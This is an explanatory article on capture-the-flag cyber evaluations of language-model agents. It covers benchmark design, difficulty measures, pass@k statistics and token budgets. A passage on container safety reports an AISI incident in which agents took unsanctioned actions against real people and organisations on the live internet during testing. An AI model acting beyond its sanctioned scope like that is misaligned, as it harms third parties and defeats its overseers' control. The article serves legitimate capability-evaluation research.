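# Capture-the-flag cyber evaluations of language-model agents and how their performance tracks coding ability

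## What a capture-the-flag test of an AI agent is

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a deliberately vulnerable system or puzzle that hides a secret string, the flag. Producing the flag shows that a player has solved the challenge. Security students and professionals have competed in CTFs since the 1990s, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly given the same challenges to language models. The results are now the main public evidence of how well AI systems can find and exploit security weaknesses. Developers test new models this way before release, and government institutes in Britain and the United States run their own tests. Most challenges involve reading or writing code, so the scores are also evidence about whether a language model's hacking skill is separate from its programming skill or develops along with it.

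A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to make the system do something it should not. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of that flaw. Many vulnerabilities have no known exploit, and CTF challenges test, in large part, the ability to go from noticing a flaw to exploiting it.

### Competitions and categories

The game became known through DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. It has two main formats. In a jeopardy-style contest, the organisers publish a list of independent challenges, each worth points, and teams solve as many as they can. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs a copy of the same flawed services and repairs its own copy while stealing flags from the other teams' copies. Tests of AI agents mostly use the jeopardy format because it needs no opponent.

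Competitions vary widely in level. picoCTF introduces high-school students to computer security. CSAW, New York University's annual contest, draws more experienced participants. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) report in *NYU CTF Bench* that over 3,000 students and professionals take part in its preliminary round. CSAW's challenge writers assign each challenge between 1 and 500 points, based on how hard they think it is.

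Organisers sort challenges into categories whose names recur across contests. In a web challenge, the solver has to find a request that a running website handles wrongly, which requires knowing how browsers and servers communicate. In cryptography, the solver gets an encrypted message, or access to a server that encrypts things, and must recover the original text, often using mathematics. In reverse engineering, the solver must work out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Binary exploitation, or "pwn" in players' slang, also starts from a finished program, but the solver has to make it misbehave while it runs, usually through a mistake in how it manages memory. In forensics, the solver has to recover information from a damaged file, a disk copy or a recording of network traffic. Most contests also have a miscellaneous category for challenges that don't fit the others,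 such as those involving mobile apps.

Shao and colleagues list programming or the close reading of code among the skills for each of these categories, though in forensics it is one skill among many, and they add that solvers need common sense.

### One run, from start to finish

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing commands and reading their results. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this loop possible by giving the model tools, memory and instructions. In a toy challenge, for example, the agent might have to decode a note written in a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter.

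The evaluator first packages the task. *InterCode* (2023), the framework behind the first large CTF test of language models, defines a task as an instruction, a set of files and a hidden flag. For the toy challenge, the instruction might be to decode the note and put the bird it names inside flag{ }. The one file contains the line WKH IODJ LV VSDUURZ, and the hidden flag is flag{sparrow}. The benchmark of Shao and colleagues stores the flag in the same record as the task description. However, the software gives the solver only the description, the listed files and the address of any server it has to contact, which is the same information human entrants at CSAW had.

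The scaffold then starts an isolated machine, usually a container, which is a sealed software environment that behaves like a separate computer. It comes with programming languages, debuggers and common security tools installed. If the challenge involves a website or other service, that runs in its own container.

*Cybench* (2024), a later benchmark, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model gives a response containing an action, the action yields an observation, and the observation goes into the agent's memory before the next response. With the encrypted note, an agent might first list the files, find only one, and print it. The text looks like a shift cipher, in which every letter has moved the same number of places along the alphabet, so the agent writes a few lines of Python that undo each possible shift. One of the 25 resulting lines reads THE FLAG IS SPARROW. Even this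 puzzle has a vulnerability, since the cipher allows only 25 keys, and an exploit, the short program that tries them all.

The agent submits flag{sparrow} and a program compares the string with the stored answer. The rules for this step vary a little. For example, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, ignores capitalization and allows three submissions per challenge. A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0, with no human judging the attempt.

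A test needs a limit to stop an agent that never finds the flag. Early tests capped the number of turns, but the usual limit now is a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier challenges and up to 50 million on its harder ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), weights the tokens, so the two budgets are not directly comparable. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the budget for CTF challenges is one million weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. The last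 term is included because an agent rereads its own transcript many times in a long run.

### Why evaluators use the format

The main advantage of CTF challenges is that they can be checked automatically. A hundred can run overnight without anyone reading the transcripts or arguing over whether an answer deserves credit. Shao and colleagues add that CTF challenges demand procedural knowledge, while the multiple-choice tests common in AI research only require choosing the right option. These abilities do seem to differ. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines jeopardy challenges, attack-defence rounds, simulated networks and knowledge quizzes. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) summarises its results as showing that models' security knowledge does not translate into an ability to attack or defend.

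Competitions also record how people did on the same problems, which most AI benchmarks don't. These records are becoming less useful as a human baseline because competitors now use AI. The 2026 DEF CON qualifier banned teams that were wholly or mainly autonomous but let humans use language models, and its scoreboard showed each team's declared level of AI use. Contests that separate AI-assisted teams from human teams are still informative. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that, in tests on the training platform Hack The Box, AI-assisted teams were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

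Running the test in a container is also safer. Some of the commands a solver needs would do irreversible damage on a real system, as *InterCode* points out, but they do no harm in a container as long as it stays sealed. AISI had been testing models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, reasoning that a real attacker would have the same tools. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one such evaluation. According to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), there were 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July, with 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. None of these actions succeeded, and none is known to have caused harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, with tighter limits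 on internet access and live monitoring of runs, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

### What the format leaves out

A jeopardy challenge is a small problem with a guaranteed solution, because its author planted the flaw and the solver knows there is one to find. Someone breaking into a company has no such guarantee and must also decide where to look, what to try first and when to give up on a line of attack. *CTFExplorer* (2026) is a benchmark that gives an agent several targets at once, because tests on one challenge at a time cannot measure any of this. AISI says that even the expert-level challenges in its own suite test particular skills "in isolation", while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, evaluators have built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to link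 many steps into one attack.

Jeopardy challenges also have no opponent. Nobody is watching for intruders, so the agent isn't penalized for clumsy attempts that would set off alarms at a real company. The challenges don't test the defensive half of the attack-defence game either, in which players find and repair flaws in their own services while under attack. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can find and exploit a given kind of flaw than that it could do so undetected.

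All-or-nothing scoring also loses information. An agent that completes most of a long solution but fails at the end gets the same zero as one that never understood the question. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) addresses this by giving partial credit for progress. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises the converse problem that only the flag is checked, not how the agent got it, so a lucky or illegitimate route scores as well as a skilled one.

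### InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench

Purpose-built automated systems played capture the flag before language models did. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which these systems found and patched software flaws with no human help. Early work on chatbots was much more modest, and one study tested three of them by hand on seven challenges.

*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first broad test, InterCode-CTF. Two of the researchers assembled its 100 tasks from picoCTF in six hours, checking each one by solving it on the competition's website and again in their container. The agent had ten turns. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, solved 40 tasks. GPT-3.5 and two open models could not reliably write commands in a format the scaffold could run, so they have no score.

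Half of GPT-4's successes were in "general skills", the picoCTF category for beginners' exercises with the command line and simple scripts. Every task it solved took fewer than five turns, and when its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes. Yang and colleagues concluded that language agents had "rudimentary cybersecurity knowledge" and could not carry out multi-step security tasks without further help. This was a fair conclusion about one model given a plain prompt, but it was weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could have done with better software around it. The task total was also slightly too high, since *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a later study on the same tasks, dropped some of them as unsolvable in that environment.

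NYU CTF Bench, a year later, was a much harder test. Shao and colleagues started with 568 CSAW challenges and verified that 200 still worked. They ran five models, gave each one five tries at every challenge with a 48-hour limit, and counted a challenge as solved if any try succeeded. They report results by category as percentages, which work out to 10 of the 200 challenges for GPT-4 and 8 each for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. The two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none.

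| Category | InterCode-CTF tasks (Yang and colleagues) | Solved by GPT-4 | NYU CTF Bench tasks (Shao and colleagues) | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 33 | 20 | – | – |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 7 | 51 | 5 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 4 | 52 | 0 |
| Forensics | 15 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| Web | 2 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | – | – | 24 | 0 |
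| Total | 100 | 40 | 200 | 10 |

Only ten challenges were solved, so the counts within categories are too small to show much about where models are strong. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which surveys the benchmarks up to mid-2026, finds that models do best in text-heavy categories such as cryptography and forensics and worse in binary exploitation. GPT-4's result in cryptography, where it solved none of the 52 challenges, does not fit that pattern.

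The comparison with humans was even less reliable. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 CSAW final, above the median of 1,321 for the 53 teams, but scored no points on either round from 2023. Because one challenge can be worth 500 points, a few solves are enough to lift a model past the median team. Shao and colleagues attribute part of the variation to randomness in the models' output.

These numbers are now out of date. In April 2026, AISI wrote that the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks two years earlier. No model had completed any of AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Researchers still use some of the old benchmarks. For example, *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten recent models on all 200 NYU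 challenges, and Claude 4.5 Opus solved the most. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) used the picoCTF tasks to test models small enough to run locally.

### Who runs the tests now

University groups built the first benchmarks, but much of the testing has since moved to organisations with a stake in whether a model is safe to release, most obviously its developers. OpenAI tested its open-weight models on more than 100 public CTF challenges at collegiate and professional level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school challenges because they were too easy to give a useful signal about risk. Meta used the 40 Cybench challenges to assess risk in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

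Governments also run their own tests. AISI has done so since 2023 and sorts its challenges into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a public set called CTF-Archive from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform at Arizona State University. In July 2026 CAISI reported success rates on CTF-Archive of 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 39.3% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The margins of error are near three points, so GPT-5.5 may not be better than Mythos Preview, but both clearly outperformed GLM-5.2.

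Private firms also do some of this testing, often at a developer's request. Irregular is a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how the model did on three suites that the lab ran for OpenAI. The first consists of "atomic" challenges, which are short, well-defined, CTF-style tasks. The model solved 20 of the 22 at least once, so the suite has little left to measure. In the second suite, made up of multi-stage scenarios, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. The third, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, up from 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest grade.

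## How the difficulty of a challenge is measured

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the challenges were. GPT-4, for example, scored 40% on InterCode-CTF but 5% on NYU CTF Bench, largely because the second set is much harder. Evaluators describe difficulty in five main ways: by the points a competition awards, the audience it targets, the tiers that experts assign, the time the first team took to solve the challenge, and the hours an expert needs. The first three are judgements that people can make before anyone has tried the challenge, while the last two are records or estimates of how long people take to solve it. All five describe difficulty for humans, which may differ from difficulty for a model.

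### Points and audiences

A challenge's points reflect how hard the organisers expect it to be. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, where easy ones were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000. Organisers choose such numbers to make a good game, so a 1,000-point challenge doesn't necessarily take twice the skill of a 500-point one. Points also aren't comparable across contests, since the hardest challenges at CSAW are worth 500 points, the same as the medium ones in this contest.

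Point values and solve counts can also rank challenges differently by difficulty. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an AI agent's performance in a competition on the security of industrial systems, run by the firm Dragos. Of the two challenges the agent left unsolved, three human teams solved Moot Force, worth 1,000 points, but no competitor solved Kiddy Tags – 1, worth 600. The solve count isn't necessarily the better guide, because a challenge that no one solves may be unclear or broken rather than hard.

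A coarser measure of difficulty is the level of the audience a contest is meant for. Tang and colleagues distinguish contests for schools, such as picoCTF, from university contests such as CSAW and expert ones such as DEF CON. OpenAI and AISI were using much the same division by 2024, according to *Cybench*. OpenAI's three sets were high-school, collegiate and professional. But an audience level describes a whole contest, and the challenges within a contest vary a lot in difficulty. In the contest Tang and colleagues ran, most challenges were at CSAW's level or slightly above it, but one or two were closer to picoCTF and two or three approached DEF CON.

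### First solve time

*Cybench* uses an objective measure of difficulty called first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a challenge in the original competition. Teams have a reason to hurry, since the first to solve a challenge often gets extra points or a prize.

*Cybench* has 40 tasks from four competitions: 17 from Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert, a contest in Hong Kong. Sixteen are cryptography tasks, eight are web, six are reverse engineering, and the other ten are forensics, binary exploitation or miscellaneous. First solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold difference, and the tasks are spaced so that the time rises by a roughly similar factor at each step. All four competitions have the same audience level, professional, so that label alone doesn't distinguish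 easier tasks from harder ones.

The times depend on more than a challenge's difficulty. They measure elapsed time, so they include any period when the fastest team was working on another challenge. They also depend on who entered. Cyber Apocalypse had 4,493 teams and GlacierCTF had 831, and the fastest team in a larger field will tend to solve the same problem sooner.

SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF announced every first solve automatically, which gave the researchers precise times. Hack The Box published no first solves, so the researchers took the earliest time for each challenge among the eight teams that had finished all of them. Some other team may have solved a particular challenge faster, so these figures are upper limits on the first solve times.

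First solve time was measured most loosely for HKCert. Its organisers announced, 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, that four teams had solved a task called MOTP. They had released a second batch of challenges at the four-hour mark without listing its contents. The researchers assumed that MOTP was in that batch, partly because the organisers had labelled it "easy", and so recorded its first solve time as 52 minutes. The organisers' opinion of the task's difficulty therefore influenced a measure that was meant to be objective. If the assumption is wrong, the true time could be more than five times as long.

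MOTP also shows how far a difficulty label and a solve time can diverge. *Cybench* doesn't compare MOTP directly with any other task, but it describes Cell, a task with the highest difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench, as about as hard as one that took the first team 45 minutes to solve. Cell is far harder than MOTP by the organisers' ratings, but slightly easier by these rough time estimates.

### Subtasks and the 2024 results

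Models in 2024 could not solve most of the 40 tasks in *Cybench*, and a task that every model fails does not distinguish one model from another. The benchmark therefore splits each task into subtasks, which are questions about the intermediate steps that the agent is asked in order. MOTP, which involves a login page protected by one-time passwords, has five. In the first, the agent must name the file that contains the account credentials. In the second, it must name the file that contains the main flaw, and in the last, it must submit the flag.

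This gives three scores. Unguided performance, the ordinary test, is whether the agent finds the flag without any subtasks. Subtask-guided performance is whether it finds the flag after working through the earlier questions. Subtask performance is the share of all the questions it answers correctly. In the example run on MOTP, GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the other four right, so it scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 4/5 for subtask performance.

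In the main experiment, eight models each had one attempt at each task, with 15 turns in the unguided test and five turns per subtask in the guided one.

| Model | Solved unguided (of 40) | Longest first solve time among those | Solved with subtasks (of 40) | Subtask performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 11 min | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 min | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 11 min | 5 | 36.8% |
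| o1-preview | 4 | 11 min | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 9 min | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 9 min | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 9 min | 2 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 9 min | 3 | 8.2% |

The hardest task that any agent solved unaided had taken the first human team 11 minutes. Between them, the agents solved 73% of the tasks at or below that time and none above it. The limit held when the researchers gave the two strongest models three attempts each and tried four scaffolds. The hardest task, Robust CBC, took the first human team 136 times as long, and the agents could not finish it even when a subtask pointed them to the right technique.

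For these models, first solve time was a good predictor of success. The exact threshold depended largely on the set-up, which allowed only 15 turns and let the agent remember only the last three. *Cybench* is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

A different model ranks first on each of the three scores, partly because some models submit answers less often than others. GPT-4o did poorly on subtasks mainly because it often ran out of turns before submitting an answer. It answered 49% of the questions, compared with 78% for o1-preview, but the two were right about equally often when they did answer. Partial credit can therefore depend on how readily a model answers as well as on its skill.

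Guidance made some harder tasks solvable. GPT-4o solved MOTP this way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a more interactive terminal and three attempts, solved a task with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. But in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer task with subtasks than without them, so the effect of guidance is hard to distinguish from chance at this sample size.

The public leaderboard on the Cybench website lists the first solve time of the hardest task each model has solved. That number is easy to understand but unreliable, because it depends on a single success. GPT-4o's guided figure of 52 minutes, for example, comes from one run at one task whose time was partly a guess. Giving harder tasks more weight is a steadier way to use the same data. When the researchers weighted each task by the logarithm of its first solve time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score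 fell from 17.5% to 8.4%, because the seven tasks it solved were easy. The models' ranking stayed the same apart from ties.

### AISI's four tiers

AISI sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels and gives the number of tasks at each level in a 70-task subset of the full 96-task suite. AISI keeps this subset for comparisons over time.

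| Tier | Who could typically solve it | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

The boundaries are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience.

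Scores have risen at every level. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* they completed 50%. Expert scores rose from zero before April 2025 to the 73% that AISI reported for Claude Mythos Preview a year later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers AISI's next results, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also scored 99% on practitioner tasks, and every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, so only the expert tier, the highest of the four, still separated the best models.

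The Decoder describes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as within the margin of error but doesn't give the margin. All four expert scores match whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), which is the total that five attempts at each of 21 tasks would produce. AISI used five attempts per task for Mythos Preview in April. If the scores do come from 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 led by three successes.

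The usual error bar is wider than that. In their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. They note that this error mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the test, and much less the model's randomness. With 21 tasks and a score of 71.4%, one standard error could be as large as 10 percentage points. With only the eight expert tasks in the 70-task subset, it could be 16 points.

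The order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is uncertain. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence of a difference in ability, particularly since both models faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both.

Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6%, which is similar in size to these differences and would amount to five attempts out of 105. AISI received a newer version of the model after its first report, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports stronger cyber results for that version, so it cannot easily explain a lower score. The GPT-5.5 comparison also seems to have used the old version, since it repeats the old version's result on AISI's simulated corporate network. The Decoder gives no reason for the change. Repeating the test or slightly revising the task set would be enough to cause it, and the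 suite did grow from 95 tasks in the GPT-5.5 evaluation to 96 by July.

The tiers also help compare models below the frontier. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. An average over the whole suite could have hidden failures on the hard tasks if a model did well on the easy ones.

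### Expert hours

AISI also assigns each task in the suite the number of hours a cyber expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks. Experts estimated the hours for the rest, and AISI says these estimates could be too high or too low. Unlike a first solve time, this figure is meant to describe a competent professional rather than the quickest of several thousand teams, and it doesn't depend on what else was happening in a contest. However, human timings are expensive to collect. The suite has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. These hours are the basis of time-horizon estimates, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

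A task's length and the experience it requires can differ. An experienced person may need ten minutes for a problem that a beginner could never solve, and a long task may consist of many easy steps. AISI's results suggest that this distinction matters for models. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token budget, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Yet it failed 29% of its attempts at expert-tier tasks. Unless AISI left some of the expert tasks out of the timed set, most of the tasks that GPT-5.5 still fails take a human expert less than eight hours.

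### Partial credit on whole machines

*Cybench* gives partial credit by asking the agent questions, which also give it hints. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* avoids this by grading a recording of the run afterwards. In each of the ten challenges in its benchmark, DeepRed, the agent attacks a complete virtual machine from another machine on a private network. For each challenge, the researchers turned a published solution into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent reached.

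Grading a long recording by hand took up to an hour even after practice, so the researchers had one language model summarise each run and another mark the checkpoints. They compared the results with human grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Human graders agreed with one another at 0.78, and the best pair of models agreed with the humans at 0.72. Every pipeline that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries scored below zero, so one weak model in the pipeline can make automatic partial credit unreliable.

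GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, completing an average of 35% of checkpoints over three runs per challenge. The next model, MiniMax-M1, completed 22%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. In preliminary testing, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so all-or-nothing scoring would have barely distinguished the agents.

These results look much weaker than AISI's, although DeepRed came out in the same year and its challenges have low to moderate difficulty for people. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. DeepRed excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and the final ten included no Claude model and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.1. All ten ran in the same general-purpose scaffold, which may have suited some better than others.

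Runs also had a limit of 60 steps, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average. More steps might not have helped much, however. The researchers found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, repeating failed commands or starting over.

The tasks are probably another large part of the explanation. An AISI expert challenge tests one difficult skill in a self-contained problem, while a DeepRed machine requires several ordinary skills in sequence, because the agent has to find a way in, notice what it has gained, and use that to get full control. The agents did best on machines that followed a familiar route from a flawed website to administrator rights, and worst on those with unusual clues, where they had to search widely and keep track of what they found. The study did not vary the models, the step limit and the type of task separately, so it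 can't show how much each one matters.

Checkpoint scores also fail to account for difficulty, because every checkpoint counts equally. Finding an open service counts as much as taking over the machine, and a solution that splits the early steps into more checkpoints gives more credit for easy work. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean that an agent is about a third of the way to succeeding.

### Easy for people, hard for models

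AISI acknowledges that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. In the contest run by Tang and colleagues, where agents attempted the same new challenges as the human teams, the best agent solved a challenge that the organisers considered hard but failed one that they considered easy. This agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and solved 12 of the 17 challenges for 4,900 points, which would have put it second. Given the point values, it must have solved eight of the nine easy challenges, three of the six medium ones and one of the two hard ones.

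Its developers then retried the five failures with a person watching and offering occasional hints, and solved two more. These were worth 800 points together, so they must have been the remaining easy challenge and a medium one. Tang and colleagues describe one of the two, a reverse-engineering task in which a program with a graphical window reveals the flag when the user enters the right password. The agent's machine had no display, an obstacle that a human player with an ordinary laptop would never have faced. The agent used its whole budget trying to make the program run, until a person suggested reading the code instead.

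Agents found cryptography and forensics comparatively easy, while people had the advantage in reverse engineering. This evidence is weak because each category had only two to five challenges, and the results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three scaffolds solved all three cryptography challenges and a fourth solved none. Two of the scaffolds failed both web challenges, largely because their tools could not maintain a session with a website. Many of the human players also had an AI assistant, so their results don't measure human ability alone.

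*AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of challenges in attacking AI systems, found mismatches in both directions between how hard challenges were for people and for models. People averaged 41.6 hours on a challenge called bear4, which 82% of them solved, while the models that solved it took about a minute. No model solved the two challenges that took people longest, at 2,440 and 2,099 hours. But three models solved a challenge called turtle in 10% of their attempts, although people averaged 1,297 hours on it.

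Such figures almost certainly measure the time from when a person opened the challenge to when they submitted the flag, including sleep, work and periods when they lost interest. They can't be working time, since 2,440 hours is more than 100 days without a break. Bear4 may have been an easy problem that people left for a day or two. Some apparent mismatches between human and machine difficulty are therefore faults in the human measurement. The agent without a display is better evidence of a real difference, because the cause of its failure is known.

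## What a success rate means: attempts, budgets and scaffolds

A success rate depends on the difficulty of the challenges, but also on how many attempts the agent gets, how much text or money it can use on each attempt, and what software surrounds the model. Evaluators differ on all of these settings, and their choices can change one model's score on the same challenges by more than 40 percentage points.

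### One attempt and many

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. Evaluators could measure pass@k by making k attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would be noisy. They usually make a larger number of attempts, n, and use a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If c of the n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

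pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

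Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 2/5, or 40%. Three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so pass@2 is 70%. One of the ten possible groups of three contains only failures, so pass@3 is 90%.

Calculating pass@2 directly from the 40% success rate, without the formula, gives 1 − 0.6², or 64%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. Chance errors in the measured success rate don't cancel out, because a rate that is too low raises the predicted chance of repeated failure by more than a rate that is too high by the same amount lowers it.

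A benchmark's average pass@1 is a poor guide to how much repeated attempts will help. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software. The best score without extended reasoning was 17.9% in one attempt, by Claude Sonnet 4. Four months later, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 28.9% in one attempt and 66.7% in thirty. Repetition may not explain all of that rise, because Anthropic also removed a $2 limit on each attempt. But thirty attempts at a task cost about $45, or $1.50 each, so the limit probably mattered less than the repetition.

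Sonnet 4.5 failed all thirty attempts at a third of the tasks. If it had a 28.9% chance on every task, all thirty attempts at a task would fail with probability 0.711³⁰, or about 1 in 28,000, and it would almost certainly have solved the whole benchmark. Even with a 17.9% chance on every task, it would have solved over 99% of them. A task with a 10% chance of success would go unsolved in thirty attempts only 4% of the time, so most of the unsolved tasks must have had a chance of a few percent or less.

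The other two-thirds of the tasks had, on average, around a 43% chance of being solved. The two scores alone can't show whether those tasks were all moderately hard or whether the model solved some nearly every time and others rarely. A wide spread is more likely, since Wang and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the task. The two models they checked succeeded only about 10% of the time on the 65.7% of the benchmark where the known input that triggers the flaw was longer than 100 bytes.

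Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how failure rates fall with repeated attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate over many tasks shrinks much more slowly, because after a few attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks where p is tiny. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average pass@1 is 50% and the average pass@k is k/(k+1), which is about 97% at thirty attempts. If p were 50% on every task, only about one task in a billion would remain unsolved after thirty attempts.

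If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then −log(pass@k) falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. When b is smaller, more tasks are almost never solved, and pass@k rises more slowly with k. Predicting the effect of many attempts therefore requires the results for each task.

CTF scores also flatten as attempts increase. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks with one attempt per task and 53 with ten, while GPT-4o solved 26 and 43.

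A new model can sometimes do in one attempt what took an older model many. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more of Cybench in one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, which was two months older, solved in ten. The web page *CyberGym*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% in a single attempt. Four months earlier, Sonnet 4.5 had needed thirty attempts to reach that level.

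Pass@k is most informative about someone who can retry freely and recognise a success, while pass@1 is a better guide to someone who must succeed on the first try. But even "one attempt" can include retries. The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let agents submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. On five benchmarks outside security, this raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first submission. The effect on CTF challenges is probably smaller, because a flag is hard to guess and easy to recognise.

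### Token budgets

A token budget ends some attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, measured this effect. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. Both let the agent condense its earlier history so that a long run would fit within the amount of text a model can take in at once. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

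AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. If the pattern continued, gaining that much again would require a billion tokens per attempt.

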